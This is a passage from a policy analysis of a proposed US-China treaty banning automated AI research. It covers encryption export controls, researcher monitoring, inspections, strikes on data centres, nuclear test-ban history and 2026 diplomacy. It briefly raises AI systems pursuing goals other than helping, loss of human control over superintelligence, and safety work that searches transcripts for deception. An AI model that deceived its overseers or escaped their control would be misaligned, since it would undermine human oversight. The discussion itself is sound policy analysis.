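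To deal with such cases, the draft relies on a research controls division that would answer researchers' questions and move subjects between classes as the field changed. Each country would also give scientists a secure way to report restricted discoveries they made by accident. A reporting system like this would have contained the transformer only if its inventors had recognised its importance and held back from publishing it, despite the usual reasons to publish.

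### The lesson of encryption

The United States has tried to control the spread of software ideas before. During the Cold War it classed encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. By the 1990s banks and internet companies needed strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program in 1991 that soon spread abroad. His supporters later printed its code in a book, because the export rules treated books differently from software.

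Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued when officials told him he needed an export licence to publish his own encryption code. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the Constitution, and in 2000 an appeals court reached the same conclusion in another case. The government had meanwhile loosened its rules on commercial encryption, and in 2000 it dropped most of the remaining limits.

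Critics of a research ban conclude that a government cannot keep algorithms from leaving the country. Scher and colleagues cite the same export rules as a precedent, because the rules held back private work on encryption for decades. They add that a precedent shows that a measure is politically and practically feasible, but not that it would achieve its purpose. They also cite the American law of 1946 that made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Whether that law is constitutional is unsettled. The government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide.

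A leak would do less damage to this ban than it did to the American encryption rules. Anyone with an ordinary computer could use Zimmermann's program, so one leaked copy defeated the rules. A new training method is of limited use without many chips, which inspectors would be watching. The encryption rules also had to work against the rest of the world, whereas this ban would have the support of both leading AI powers. The constitutional objection remains, because a law that forbids publishing a discovery would be harder to defend in an American court than one that forbids companies to use it in training. American negotiators might therefore have to settle for a ban on use.

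### Keeping track of the researchers

Article IX sets out how to check that banned research has stopped. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in nearby fields, explained the rules and punished violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted work, sometimes with someone from the researcher's own government in the room. They would also track where those people worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The version of Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have officials monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

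Scher and colleagues think this is practical because, by their estimate, only a few hundred of the about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies are critical. The head of Amazon's AI laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to build a leading model. As an example of how to support people who lose their work, Scher and colleagues cite a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapon scientists to do peaceful research.

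But secret programmes can be much larger than this. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union built up a hidden germ-weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, which President Yeltsin admitted only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, so a treaty with interviews and auditors should do better. Even so, a government that could hide tens of thousands of biologists could probably hide a few hundred programmers.

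Automation weakens the case further, because the estimate of 5,000 assumes that people do the research. If AI agents can do most of it, a country could comply with every interview and employment check while a dozen engineers supervised the forbidden work. Inspectors would then depend on finding the chips the agents used.

Governments could also abuse a system for tracking scientists. The authors accept this risk but consider it smaller than the risk of the present course, in which one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling a superintelligence. Their comparison depends on superintelligence being close and on its first owner being able to control it, though they doubt the second assumption elsewhere.

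### Enforcement against a great power

Under the MIRI draft, any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours. Inspectors could make up to 20 of these visits a year in one country. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each visit by consensus, so China and the United States, the two countries most able to build a superintelligence, could each veto inspections on their own territory, whereas Baruch had insisted in 1946 that nobody should have a veto over punishments.

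Under the proposal, national intelligence agencies would fill the gap. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments, and each would make its own judgement. A member with a concern could demand an answer within five days, compared with the ten allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Under Article XII, members would start with sanctions and similar pressure if there was time. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The attacker would have to announce its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. They argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and makes abuse easier to identify.

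A threat to strike data centres is believable against a country without nuclear weapons, but much less so between the United States and China. Few people would expect Beijing to accept an American strike on a data centre in China as lawful enforcement, whatever agreement it had signed. An American president would face the same pressure to retaliate if China struck a data centre in the United States.

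A member could leave on a year's notice, rather than the three months the NPT requires, but would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. Nobody could force the United States or China to do that. The authors mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's data centres, or chips that would stop working unless several governments renewed their licences. Ansari rated the joint licensing of large training runs as speculative, and no army would want its rival to be able to shut down its country's data centres.

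### Safeguards and arms control do different jobs

The IAEA mostly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not use their civilian nuclear programmes to make them. Countries with nuclear weapons have used separate treaties to check one another. People who propose "an IAEA for AI" usually want inspectors who can check the leading AI powers, which is not the IAEA's main role.

| | Safeguards on civilian programmes | Arms control between rivals |
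|---|---|---|
| Countries inspected | Mainly those without nuclear weapons | Countries that have the weapons |
| Inspectors | Staff of an international agency | Each side's own officials, satellites and spies |
| What they check | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Missiles, bombers and warheads |
| Main secrets at risk | Commercial | Military |
| If a country cheats | The agency reports it to the Security Council | The other side can stop complying |

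The recognised nuclear-weapon states accepted inspections at a few civilian sites because refusing everything would have looked unfair, and those inspections do not stop them from making more bombs. The same arrangement for AI would leave the United States and China free to automate their AI research while inspectors checked countries such as Brazil and Japan.

A ban on automated research would need features from both columns of the table: it would have to bind rivals, as arms control does, and reach inside working laboratories, as safeguards do. The American and Soviet arms treaties mostly avoided the need to do both by counting large objects. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could monitor a factory's gates for up to 13 years and check vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but they could not go inside. Monitoring the gates would not work for a research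 ban, because results can leave a laboratory through a cable.

### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test ban negotiations show what happens when rivals need to inspect each other's territory. By the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all said they wanted to ban every nuclear test. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air, in space and under water, but an underground explosion could look like a small earthquake. American officials therefore wanted to send teams to inspect the sites of some ambiguous tremors.

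In December 1962 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. He believed American officials had told his diplomats this would be enough. The Americans had been asking for eight to ten, and in early 1963 they came down to seven. Khrushchev suspected the inspectors would be spies, and Kennedy doubted the Senate would accept fewer inspections. The two sides also failed to settle how large an area a team could search.

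The difference between three and seven visits a year mattered more for politics than for catching cheats. Suppose instruments picked up 70 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. Three visits would give a 4 per cent chance of investigating any one secret test, and seven would give 10 per cent. Neither figure would have satisfied an American senator who thought the Soviet Union would cheat.

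In August 1963 the three governments banned the tests that they could detect from a distance and left underground testing legal. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand underground tests. A treaty against all tests followed only in 1996 and has never taken effect. Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 treaty as an example of governments fitting a rule to what they could verify.

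An AI treaty written that way would ban very large training runs, which are hard to hide. Like the test ban, it would be worth having, but it would not restrict automated research, which is the most worrying activity and one that inspectors could not see.

### How much a rival could see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) offers a general explanation for such failures. Countries would save money by agreeing not to arm, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, which must reveal enough to show that a country is complying without revealing so much that it puts the country in danger. Agreement is possible only if:

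access needed to detect cheating ≤ access a country can safely allow

They found that this condition undermined arms control in three cases: Iraq after the 1991 war, the great powers between the world wars, and the Soviet-American rivalry. These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. The theory also fits the missile treaties, because satellites can count missile silos without revealing how to build a better missile.

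Automated research fits the condition badly. The logs that show who did the work also contain the methods a company most wants to keep from competitors. McCandlish made a similar point when he defended the redactions in METR's study of Anthropic. A check that gave a rival more assurance would usually expose more secrets. Under the MIRI draft, a developer above the lower threshold would have to submit all its training code and data. The technical body's staff could not take copies away, but they would report what they learned to both governments.

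A halt would make those secrets less valuable while it lasted, since nobody could legally use them in a large run. If the halt collapsed, the country that was behind would start again with its rival's methods. Governments could reduce this risk by letting inspectors report only whether a company had complied, much as treaty inspectors counted warheads that stayed under a cover. Nobody has developed a comparable way to inspect research logs, where the same paragraph may contain both evidence of a violation and the secret.

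### What the leaders would get in return

The NPT offered its members peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons. Under the MIRI draft's version of this bargain, members could keep their chips, make new ones and run existing AI models under inspection, while countries outside could not buy advanced chips or the machines that make them. Governments with no AI industry might accept, particularly if they believed the United States and China were both serious about the ban.

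The offer is less generous than the NPT's in one respect, because civilian reactors could keep improving after 1970 without bringing their owners much closer to a bomb, whereas general-purpose AI would largely stay at its current level. China can already offer developing countries an alternative without such a freeze. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group that includes India, Brazil and Russia.

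For the United States and China, which already have the chips and the models, the only real benefit would be the other's restraint. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries agreed to stop but that company secretly continued at twice the normal pace, it would catch up in three months, about the time METR needed for its study of a cooperative company. The Chinese government has a different reason for doubt, because a ban agreed while American companies were ahead could look like an attempt to keep the United States in the lead, as the Baruch Plan did to the Soviet Union.

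Both governments might still prefer a mutual halt if they thought no one could control superintelligence. A lead would then be worthless, and cheating would endanger the cheat as much as everyone else. Scher and colleagues base their case on this danger and say that leaders who understood it would find the political will to act. Leaders who thought they could control superintelligence would reach the opposite conclusion, even if they agreed on who was ahead. Whether governments would accept a ban therefore depends more on whether officials think superintelligence can be controlled than on the ban's inspection rules.

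### What safety researchers would lose

A ban on automated research could also slow the work that would make lifting it safe. Ball opposes a ban partly for this reason, and Anthropic's figures for one week in July support him. Safety's share of AI-driven research that week was about twice its share of all AI research. If that week was typical, a ban on AI-driven research with no exemptions would affect safety research about twice as much as other AI research. Safety researchers would also have to do by hand what they now do with agents.

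A rule against AI systems doing AI research would stop an agent from testing a model for dangerous behaviour unless the law exempted such work, and somebody would then have to decide what counted as safety research. The MIRI draft restricts research topics instead, so an existing model could in principle help with alignment research that did not also make AI more capable. The draft would forbid the stronger models that some companies hope will solve alignment.

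Scher and colleagues object that early systems might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. The plan also requires that the systems either have the goal of helping or do useful work under human control despite having other goals, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of either. They concede that the plan might work if companies prepared in detail and acted far more cautiously than they do now.

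Their argument is stronger against a short pause followed by a rush than against careful use of existing models. Much safety work, such as searching transcripts for deception or trying to break a model's defences, is routine enough for current agents. A ban that allowed this work would keep some of the benefit, though companies could misuse the exemption.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

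Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the September meeting they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. An American reference to superintelligence in these talks is therefore not evidence of concern about machines that outperform humans at nearly everything.

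Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These tests would miss the models a company uses internally for research. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the practical details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

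The clearest result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. This would extend Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It said only that both countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

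Nothing the two governments have published limits automated research. The Chinese phrase about human control could cover it, since losing control is the main fear about self-improvement, and Chinese scientists helped write the 2024 red line. The phrase could equally mean that the state should control AI's behaviour and output. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, though he said AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. Bessent argues that keeping an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

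Congress could change American policy only in part. The Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 could pass a domestic limit, but Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, could veto it. A formal treaty like the one Khanna wants needs a president willing to negotiate it and a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

An agreement on smaller matters is more likely. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AI will compete for attention with their trade truce, which expires on 10 January. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a pact on common AI safety standards ready for a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico report relayed by Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. British officials have not decided what the pact would contain, and it would need American and Chinese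 approval. If Anthropic kept up the doubled pace that METR estimated, it would make nearly two years of normal progress before the Manchester summit.
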